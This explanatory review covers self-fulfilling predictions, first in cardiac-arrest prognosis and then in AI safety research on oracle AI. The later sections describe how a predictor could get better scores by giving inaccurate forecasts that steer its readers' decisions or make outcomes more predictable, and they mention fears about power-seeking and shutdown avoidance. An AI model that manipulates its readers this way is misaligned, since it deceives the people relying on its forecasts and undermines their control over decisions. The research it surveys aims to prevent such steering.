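Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, studied 2,391 patients who were comatose after a cardiac arrest. For 1,431 of them, the potential to recover was uncertain. Of these, 867 had died after doctors withdrew life support because of a poor neurological prognosis, and 564 had died of organ failure or another arrest. The records can't show what would have happened if treatment had continued, so 38 experts reviewed these cases. Several experts independently estimated each patient's chance of waking up and leaving hospital alive with continued treatment.

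At least one expert put the chance at 1% or more in 64% of the 1,431 cases, but all the experts did in only 16%. The 64% figure depends heavily on the low threshold. At least one expert put the chance at 10% or more in 14% of cases, and all of them did in just 18 cases. The median estimate was below 1%.

The experts may also have been wrong. They recognised patients who had recovered, whose records the researchers had mixed in with the others, but nobody could check the experts' estimates for the patients who had died. The experts had also built their expertise in hospitals where withdrawal was common.

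Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence from Germany in *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*. They followed 101 people who were still comatose three days after an arrest and whose doctors did not withdraw life support during the first four weeks. A year later, 67% were dead or severely disabled. Single tests were sometimes seriously wrong. In the first week, for instance, pupil and corneal reflexes were absent in 5 of the 29 tested patients who later did well. But nobody with two or more unfavourable results within 14 days had a good outcome.

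This suggests that doctors who wait and combine several tests seldom predict a poor outcome for a patient who would have recovered. However, only 33 patients in the study did well, so the true error rate could be as high as about 9%. Doctors also don't always wait for a clear result. In *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients*, they limited treatment early for about a third of the patients whose prognosis was indeterminate.

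#### From doctors' prognoses to a model's

All this evidence concerns doctors' prognoses. A model trained on their records could learn past decisions to stop treatment as if they were facts about the disease. *Self-fulfilling prophecies and machine learning in resuscitation science* (2023) describes this risk and three others: pessimistic predictions by doctors and models may reinforce each other, a model's wrong prediction may start a new self-fulfilling prophecy, and a decision that was once correct may become a self-fulfilling prophecy when treatment improves.

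*Prognostication after intracerebral hemorrhage*, a review of prognostic scores for patients with bleeding in the brain, reports that withdrawal of care has biased these scores in practice, though the size of the bias is hard to determine. Neither van Amsterdam and colleagues nor Balcarcel and colleagues describes a real machine-learning model that caused deaths in this way. The mechanism is plausible and each of its steps occurs, but how much harm it does through deployed models is unknown.

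### Predictions about a person's state of mind

Survival is easy to record, but the usual way to check a prediction that someone is anxious is to ask her later, and her answer may depend on having read the prediction. Kim's *Can an AI Evaluate a Mind It Has Already Helped Change?* lists several reasons why she might agree with the prediction. The model may have detected anxiety that was already there, or reading the prediction may have made her anxious. She may also feel the same as before but now use the model's word for it. Her answer is therefore not independent evidence that the model was right.

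Researchers can separate these effects by varying what people see. In an invented example, a model predicts anxiety in 300 people, and researchers randomly divide them into three groups.

| Group | Later report anxiety |
|---|---|
| Prediction hidden | 50 of 100 |
| Prediction shown | 62 of 100 |
| Prediction shown, and an app offers help | 40 of 100 |

Only the first group shows that the model was right about half the time. Reading the prediction led to 12 more reports of anxiety, and the app's help led to 22 fewer. A company that studied only the third group would conclude that the model was right 40% of the time, and might replace it even though the service was helping.

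The table does not show whether the 12 extra people felt more anxious or had only begun to describe themselves that way. The false genetic results described earlier raised people's concern about stress without changing their cortisol, so self-reports can change without a matching physical change. Kim recommends blinded assessments and other measures of the same condition, and points out that a clinician who has seen the model's output can't provide an independent check either. Kim's essay is a conceptual argument without data, so it doesn't establish how often any of this happens.

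### Four remedies and their costs

#### Trials of deployment

The most direct test is to give the model to randomly chosen clinicians and compare their patients' outcomes with those of other clinicians' patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues favour a cluster-randomised trial, which assigns whole groups, because a doctor who had the model for only some patients could learn things from it that affected how she treated the others. Comparing outcomes before and after deployment is cheaper, but other policies may have changed at the same time.

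Cluster trials need many patients, because patients on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes. If outcomes within a ward have a correlation of 0.05, a trial of 1,000 patients on 20 wards provides about as much information as 290 patients with independent outcomes. Balcarcel and colleagues add that a trial can take years, by which time the model may be out of date, and that the result may not apply to other hospitals.

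Withdrawing life support also complicates trials. Santos-Miranda, Glassl and colleagues (2026), in *Young ERC Resuscitation Science Masterclass Journal Club article*, discuss a reanalysis by Callaway and colleagues of a trial of two heart drugs. Doctors withdrew life support from 14% and 14.5% of the patients given the drugs and 10.8% of those given a placebo. About 94% of the patients whose life support was withdrawn died, compared with 28% of the rest. The original analysis found no significant improvement in survival. Callaway and colleagues estimated a larger benefit when they dropped the assumption that everyone who died after withdrawal would have died anyway.

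If a prognostic model leads doctors to withdraw treatment, those withdrawals are part of the model's effect, and a trial of the model should include them in its comparison. Survival alone is too narrow a measure, because a family may reasonably choose to stop treatment even when some recovery is possible. A good trial would also record when and why doctors withdrew treatment and how well the survivors recovered.

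#### Withholding some predictions

A hospital can compute a prediction for every patient but hide a random share of the predictions from its staff. The hidden cases show how accurate the model is when nobody acts on its predictions, and they provide retraining data that the predictions haven't influenced.

Hiding predictions can harm the patients whose warnings are withheld. In the heart-attack example, hiding the prediction for 100 high-risk patients would lead to 15 extra heart attacks. Withholding warnings is hard to defend once a hospital knows that they help, so the method suits the period before anyone knows whether they do. Even then, staff may learn to anticipate the hidden predictions, as the kidney clinician in Toronto did during a silent trial.

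#### Predicting the outcome of each treatment

The radiotherapy model predicted who would survive, but the hospital needed to know whose survival would depend on radiotherapy. Suppose that 55 of the 100 patients with slow-growing tumours would survive without it. Radiotherapy then saves 5 people in that group and 20 in the group with fast-growing tumours. If the hospital can treat only 100 patients, 90 people survive in total if it treats the slow-growing tumours, and 105 survive if it treats the fast-growing ones.

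Models that predict the outcome under each treatment would show this, but they need suitable data. A hospital that has treated everyone has no records of untreated patients. One that has treated only some can compare treated and untreated patients only if its records include every important factor that influenced both the doctors' choice and the outcome. Balcarcel and colleagues therefore consider randomised trials the ideal source of data.

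#### Giving less weight to influenced cases

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers should give less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions have influenced, but acknowledges that this leaves the model with less to learn from.

Excluding patients whose potential for recovery is uncertain can also leave the model with an unrepresentative sample. Of Elmer and colleagues' 2,391 patients, 26% had a good outcome. Excluding the 1,431 uncertain cases raises that figure to 65%, because the remaining patients were healthier to begin with. Counting every uncertain case as a potential recovery raises it to 86%. The true share who could have recovered lies somewhere between 26% and 86%, and reweighting the data can't determine where without further assumptions.

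The developers of the max-ICH score for brain haemorrhage built it using only data from patients who had received full treatment. Prince and colleagues suggest training models on patients whom doctors treated despite a poor forecast. Such patients show what treatment can achieve, but their doctors or families may have had reasons for hope that the records don't contain, so a model trained on them could be too optimistic about other patients.

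## Building a predictor that does not aim to influence its readers

Trials and withheld predictions can show how a medical model affected patients. For much more capable systems, AI safety researchers ask whether developers can build a predictor that gains nothing by influencing its readers.

The question comes from proposals for an "oracle AI", a system that answers questions but takes no actions of its own. Many safety researchers fear that gaining power and avoiding being switched off would help a capable system achieve almost any goal. An oracle looks safer because people decide what to do with its answers.

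But an oracle can still affect the world because people act on its answers. If its score depends on what happens, it may score better by giving answers that make events easier to predict. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) cites the extreme version of this worry, that a dead human is much more predictable than a live one.

### How a good scoring rule can reward a wrong answer

The usual way to score a yes-or-no forecast is the Brier score, which is the squared loss used throughout the earlier sections. If an event has a real chance *q* and the forecast is *p*, the expected score (lower is better) is

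$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

The first term on the right measures how uncertain the event is, and the second measures how wrong the forecast is. If the forecast can't affect the event, the first term is fixed, and a forecaster does best by reporting what she believes. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper". The logarithmic score, which developers use to train language models, is also proper.

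When the forecast affects the event, the forecaster can also lower the first term. For the group of banks whose chance of failure is 0.3 + 0.6*p* after a forecast of *p*, the only correct forecast is the fixed point, 0.75.

| Forecast | Resulting chance of failure | Uncertainty | Error | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.2400 | 0.0100 | 0.2500 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.1875 | 0 | 0.1875 |
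| 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.1344 | 0.0036 | 0.1380 |
| 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.0900 | 0.0100 | 0.1000 |

A forecast of certain failure is wrong by 10 percentage points, but it scores much better than the correct forecast because it makes the outcome less uncertain. It also causes 15 more failures per 100 banks.

In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues showed that this problem is general. They call a forecast honest if it matches what the forecaster expects to happen once it is published, so an honest forecast is a fixed point. They prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule (one under which the true belief is the only best report when the forecast doesn't affect the outcome), a dishonest forecast can score better than the only honest one, even when readers react weakly. Under fairly mild assumptions about how readers react,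 a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 almost never gets the best score.

There is also a limit on how wrong the best-scoring forecast can be. For a yes-or-no event and the Brier score, its error is at most the strength of readers' reaction multiplied by the forecast's distance from 50%. For the banks, the limit is 0.6 × 50 = 30 points, and the actual error is 10. The error equals the limit when the best-scoring forecast lies strictly between 0% and 100%. This is why the optimal model in the earlier example of the two groups, where each point of forecast moved the real chance by 0.2 points, predicted 83% when the real rate was 77%.

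A different scoring rule can make the error as small as the designer likes, if the event has only two outcomes and she knows a limit on how strongly readers react. But such a rule penalizes mistakes at some probabilities far more heavily than at others. To keep the error within about one point for the banks, an exponential rule of the kind used in the proof would penalize a small mistake near 67% more than a thousand times as heavily as the same mistake near 50%. A model trained on it might learn little about events near 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee such a small error without these uneven penalties.

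With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. In 948 simulated random cases with five outcomes, the average distance between the forecast with the best Brier score and the resulting probabilities was 0.10.

### Training methods that lead to correct forecasts

These results describe a forecaster that accounts for its own influence. Ordinary retraining does not account for that influence, as with the streaming service, so for the banks it would settle at 0.75. A method that included the forecast's effect on the banks would continue up to 1.00.

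Oesterheld and colleagues sort training methods by this difference. The results in the table hold only under suitable conditions, such as a limit on how strongly people react to predictions.

| Method | Where it leads |
|---|---|
| Retraining repeatedly on observed outcomes | A fixed point |
| Making a small adjustment after each outcome, treating it as given | A fixed point |
| Running a prediction market in which every trader is small | Close to a fixed point |
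| Trying various forecasts and reinforcing those that score well | The best-scoring forecast |
| Learning the average score of each possible forecast and choosing the best | The best-scoring forecast |
| Selecting learning algorithms by their total score over many rounds | The best-scoring forecast |

The last row is the effect that Krueger and colleagues produced when they used population-based training.

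Choosing a method from the top half of the table doesn't guarantee a predictor that won't aim to influence its readers, because a trained model may not behave in the way its training rewarded. Hudson describes a model that has learned to search through possible answers for the one with the best expected score. On historical data, this search finds the most accurate answer, since no answer can change the past. After deployment, the same search could find the answer that makes the future most predictable.

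### Accuracy, incentives and influence

Proposals for a safer predictor often mix three aims. The first is that the forecast is still correct after people have read it. The second is that nothing rewards the predictor for steering people. The third, and most demanding, is that the forecast does not influence people at all.

Suppose 40% of the banks would fail if nobody published a forecast, and engineers retrain a predictor until its forecast settles at 75%. The forecast is accurate after publication, and training never rewarded the predictor for causing failures, but publishing the forecast has raised the failure rate by 35 points. A forecast with no influence would avoid this, but most people consult a forecast because they intend to act on it. It would be useless, for example, to a regulator who wants to know which banks to rescue.

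When several forecasts would be correct, a predictor can also be accurate and still aim to influence its readers. For the bank with an S-shaped response, forecasts of about a 15%, 50% or 85% chance of failure would each be correct. A predictor that always announced 85% would be perfectly accurate, but nobody could tell from its accuracy whether it had reached 85% by chance or because something in its training favoured bank failures.

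### Asking what would happen if nobody read the answer

In 2017 Armstrong and O'Rorke proposed asking a predictor only about a world that its answer can't affect. For example, it would be asked how likely a bank would be to fail if nobody read the answer, rather than how likely the bank is to fail. Developers can train a predictor to answer such questions by hiding a random share of its answers and scoring only those. A hidden answer can't change the outcome, so a proper scoring rule again rewards the predictor for reporting its true belief.

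This removes the incentive to steer as long as nobody sees the hidden answers and they can't affect the outcome in any other way. Developers also have to keep withholding answers that might have been useful, as in the hospitals that hide some predictions from staff.

The answer may be wrong once somebody reads it. The correct answer to the new question about the banks is 40%, but if depositors read "40%" and respond as they would to any forecast, 54% of the banks fail. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) makes this objection to later versions of the idea. A person who asks the question knows that she will read the answer, so the assumption that nobody reads it is false, and the answer describes a different situation from hers.

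The objection is strongest when the reader wants to know what will happen, and weaker when she wants a baseline for a decision. In the earlier heart-attack example, a doctor could use the fact that 30% of high-risk patients have a heart attack without the preventive drug. She would still need to know how many have one with the drug, and she can't learn that by asking what would happen if nobody read the prediction.

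### Making predictors compete

A reader can instead ask for a separate forecast for each action she might take. If the forecasts affect the outcome only by influencing which action she chooses, they don't change the outcome of any given action.

But the forecasts can still affect her decision. Hudson uses an example by Othman and Sandholm in which one action has a 50% chance of success and another has 25%. They use the logarithmic score, but the Brier score, used here, creates the same incentive. If a predictor reports both chances correctly, the reader takes the first action, and the predictor's expected loss is 0.25. If it reports 20% for the first action and 25% for the second, she takes the second, and the expected loss is 0.1875. The false report goes undetected because she never tries the first action.

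In 2010 Othman and Sandholm proved that if there is one predictor and the reader always takes the action that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can remove the predictor's incentive to influence her choice. Other researchers have suggested that the reader sometimes choose at random, so that any forecast might be tested, but she would then have to take some bad actions. She could also reward the predictor according to how much she likes the result, but she would have to state exactly what she values, which is one of the hardest problems in AI safety.

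Hudson's solution is to use at least two predictors and score each by how much better it does than the average of the others. The scores always add up to zero. If an action leads to a more predictable outcome, all the predictors' forecasts improve equally, so none gains an advantage.

The reader also follows an "optimistic" rule. For each action, she believes whichever predictor gives the more favourable forecast, and then takes the action that looks best. Suppose predictors A and B both report 20% for the first action and 25% for the second. She takes the second action, their losses are equal, and both score zero. If B changes its report for the first action to the true 50%, she takes that action. B's expected loss is then 0.25 and A's is 0.34, so exposing the false report raises B's score from zero to 0.09.

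Hudson proves that under these rules the reader takes her preferred action in every equilibrium, meaning every set of reports in which no predictor could gain by changing only its own. All the predictors also report the truth about that action. Their reports about the other actions can be wrong, because those reports are never checked against an outcome. If the reader always took an action on which the predictors disagreed, they would have a reason to be accurate about every action, but the proof for that rule relies heavily on every predictor knowing the true probabilities.

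The optimistic rule's proof also makes this assumption, and without it a predictor can again have an incentive to steer the reader. Suppose both predictors correctly estimate that the first action has a 50% chance of success. The second has a 45% chance, which A estimates correctly, but B's estimate is 25%. If A reports its true estimates, the reader takes the first action and both predictors score zero. If A reports 51% for the second action, she takes that one. A's report is then wrong by 6 percentage points and B's by 20, so A's expected score is 0.20² − 0.06² = 0.036. A gains by leading her to the worse action because its estimate for that action is more accurate than B's.

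The method also works better for one person's decision than for a public forecast. A regulator might ask for a forecast about a bank for each action she could take, but this would not account for how thousands of depositors might react to a public forecast.

### Scientist AI

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents a design called Scientist AI. Its central part, the Predictor, estimates how probable statements are, given a fixed collection of data. Separate software called the Scaffold selects which estimates to release.

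The data distinguish facts from claims. A sentence on a flat-earth website enters the data as a record that the website made the claim, and the Predictor has to estimate separately whether it is true. The researchers hope this will stop the Predictor from imitating people's goals along with their words, and from learning the sycophancy common in chatbots.

#### Keeping consequences out of training

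The main safeguard is "consequence-invariant training". Nothing in training may reward or select a version of the Predictor because of the actual or expected consequences of people using its answers. The Predictor may still learn to forecast these consequences. Developers can add later events to the data for a new training run, but they can't use those events to choose between versions in the current run.

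One of the paper's examples shows that a predictor can be accurate and still influence what it predicts. A number rises or falls by 1 at each step, and the published forecast affects which way it goes. If the forecast gives a chance of a rise between 25% and 75%, that becomes the actual chance. A predictor could therefore push the number up or down indefinitely while making only accurate forecasts.

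Bengio and colleagues call training consequence-invariant if swapping possible futures that were equally likely beforehand would not change how it treats a predictor. A predictor that is itself invariant can't favour +10 over −10 in the example, because any pull toward one must come with an equal pull toward the other. They acknowledge that it could still pull the number toward zero, which the swap leaves unchanged.

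#### The reply on performative prediction

The design handles self-fulfilling forecasts by treating publishing an answer as an event whose effects the Predictor can estimate. For the bank with three correct forecasts, someone could ask how likely the bank is to fail if the system publishes 15%, and then how likely it is to fail if the system publishes 85%. Each question has one answer given the data, so the Predictor never has to choose between the correct forecasts.

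The Scaffold makes that choice using written criteria that people can audit. For example, it might publish 15% because that forecast has the lowest predicted harm. If no forecast is exactly correct, it can publish one that comes as close as possible. It can also withhold an answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the odds of a specified harm too much.

The system therefore does influence the bank, and it may choose a forecast because of its consequences. But the programmers have written the reason for that choice into the Scaffold, where others can inspect it.

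#### What the safety theorem assumes

Bengio and colleagues also consider the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor by accident. They group all possible Predictors by how well they fit the training objective, and prove that

$$\text{chance of a dangerous Predictor} \le C \times R$$

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

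Nobody can calculate either number directly. The paper argues that *R* is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In its example, a chatbot severely harms 100 people, with 100 crucial replies to each, and the Predictor would have to misjudge all 10,000 replies as safe. If 1% of Predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 1 in 10 to the power of 20,000.

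A neural network's errors are seldom independent. If the network is wrong about what harms people, that one mistake could cause thousands of errors at once. The theorem does not assume independence, and the researchers exclude honest mistakes from its scope, but without independence the example is weak evidence about the real size of *R*. The argument that *C* is small depends on consequence-invariant training, which the researchers admit is difficult to verify from a system's behaviour.

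A company would also find the training rule hard to follow, because it forbids releasing two versions of a system and keeping the one whose forecasts come true more often.

The paper does not cover several other dangers, including people misusing an honest Predictor, developers building agents on top of one, and multiple Predictors interacting.

### Reporting a range to avoid choosing

Heitzig accepts that forecasts influence people. He objects only to letting the oracle choose how. In his example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will also read the answer. A forecast of 10% would be accurate because it would discourage everyone. A forecast of 90% would also be accurate, because people would work harder and invest more. A forecast of 80% would be accurate too, but unstable, because a slightly different forecast would move the startup's chances toward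 10% or 90%.

Each of the three answers would be accurate if the oracle published it. By picking one, the oracle therefore determines how the startup will fare, and the question gives it no basis for the choice. For this reason Heitzig counts the choice as an act, and worries that a capable system could learn to pick answers that bring about outcomes that suit it. He wants the oracle to report a set of probabilities chosen by a rule that leaves the oracle no discretion.

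When the oracle announces a set of probabilities, it isn't enough for the probability that results from the announcement to lie in that set. The set containing only 10% and the set containing only 90% would both pass this test, so the oracle would still have the same choice. The range from 0% to 100% would also pass, whatever the question.

Heitzig requires more. If *C* is the reported set and *f*(*C*′) is the chance of success when people act on a set *C*′, then

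$$C = \{\, f(C') : C' \subseteq C \,\}$$

The reader may narrow the reported set to any part of it and act on that. The set must contain exactly the probabilities that could result. Several sets may meet this condition, and the oracle reports the one contained in all the others, which exists by the Knaster-Tarski theorem.

To find it, the oracle starts with the chance of success if it gives no answer, which is 40% in the example. Announcing 40% would lower the chance to 31%, so it adds 31% to the set. It then adds the chances that would result from announcing 31% alone or both numbers together, and repeats this step, moving toward a set that produces no new values.

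The founder's smallest set covers roughly 10% to 26%, with scattered values up to 40%. It omits 80% and 90% because the process starts at 40%, and people's reactions move the forecast down from there to 10%. A second version of the rule includes every forecast that would come true, and gives a range of 10% to 90%.

Heitzig also considers an oracle that can report only intervals. The analysis assumes that people's reactions vary continuously with the forecast, that a higher forecast never makes the event less likely, and that announcing a range never produces a probability outside the range that its individual values would produce. Under these assumptions, the oracle's interval runs from the no-forecast baseline to the fixed point reached by starting at that baseline and repeatedly publishing updated forecasts. For the banks with a baseline of 40%, the interval would be 40% to 75%.

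#### What the reader loses

A founder who plans to continue only if her chance of success is above 50% can't decide if all she learns is that it is between 10% and 90%. Heitzig suggests that a safety system could handle such answers by acting on the most pessimistic value or by passing the decision to a person, but a founder may have nobody to pass it to.

The rule prevents the oracle from choosing an outcome, but people still react to the range it reports. In the example, uncertainty unsettles the founder, so announcing 10% to 90% gives her about a 41% chance of success, compared with 90% if the oracle had announced 90%.

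Such a rule can also exclude a helpful forecast. Suppose the bank with the S-shaped response has a 60% chance of failing without a forecast. The interval rule would report 60% to 85%, although a forecast of 15% would also be correct and would probably save the bank. A Scaffold designed to favour less harmful forecasts would publish 15%. Heitzig offers his method as a way for Scientist AI to select an answer without anyone's discretion, but this conflicts with selecting answers to prevent harm.

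The designer still has to choose between the smallest set and the one that includes every self-fulfilling forecast. The oracle also needs information about how people would react to every set it might report, but it can observe their reaction only to the one it does report. Heitzig leaves open how it should estimate the other reactions.

### Which proposals have been tested

Only Hudson reports testing a proposal on trained models, and those tests used a toy environment. Models trained on zero-sum scores did not learn to steer the decision, even when the environment gave them an incentive to. Zero-sum training also removed steering that models had already learned, faster and more completely than removing the incentive did. These results support the basic mechanism but don't show how it would work with large language models that have different information.

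Oesterheld and colleagues calculated the best-scoring forecasts in simulated problems without training a model to find them. Krueger and colleagues did train models, and their results support the warning that the selection method can bring out an incentive to steer. Heitzig gives proofs and one worked numerical example. None of these papers reports testing a trained oracle with questions about unread answers.

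The case for Scientist AI rests on proofs and informal arguments about a system that has not yet been built. Bengio and colleagues suggest testing part of this case by training many Predictors from different starting points and searching for dangerous ones among those that fit the training objective about equally well. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous Predictors are rare, but finding none would not prove it, because the search could have missed them.
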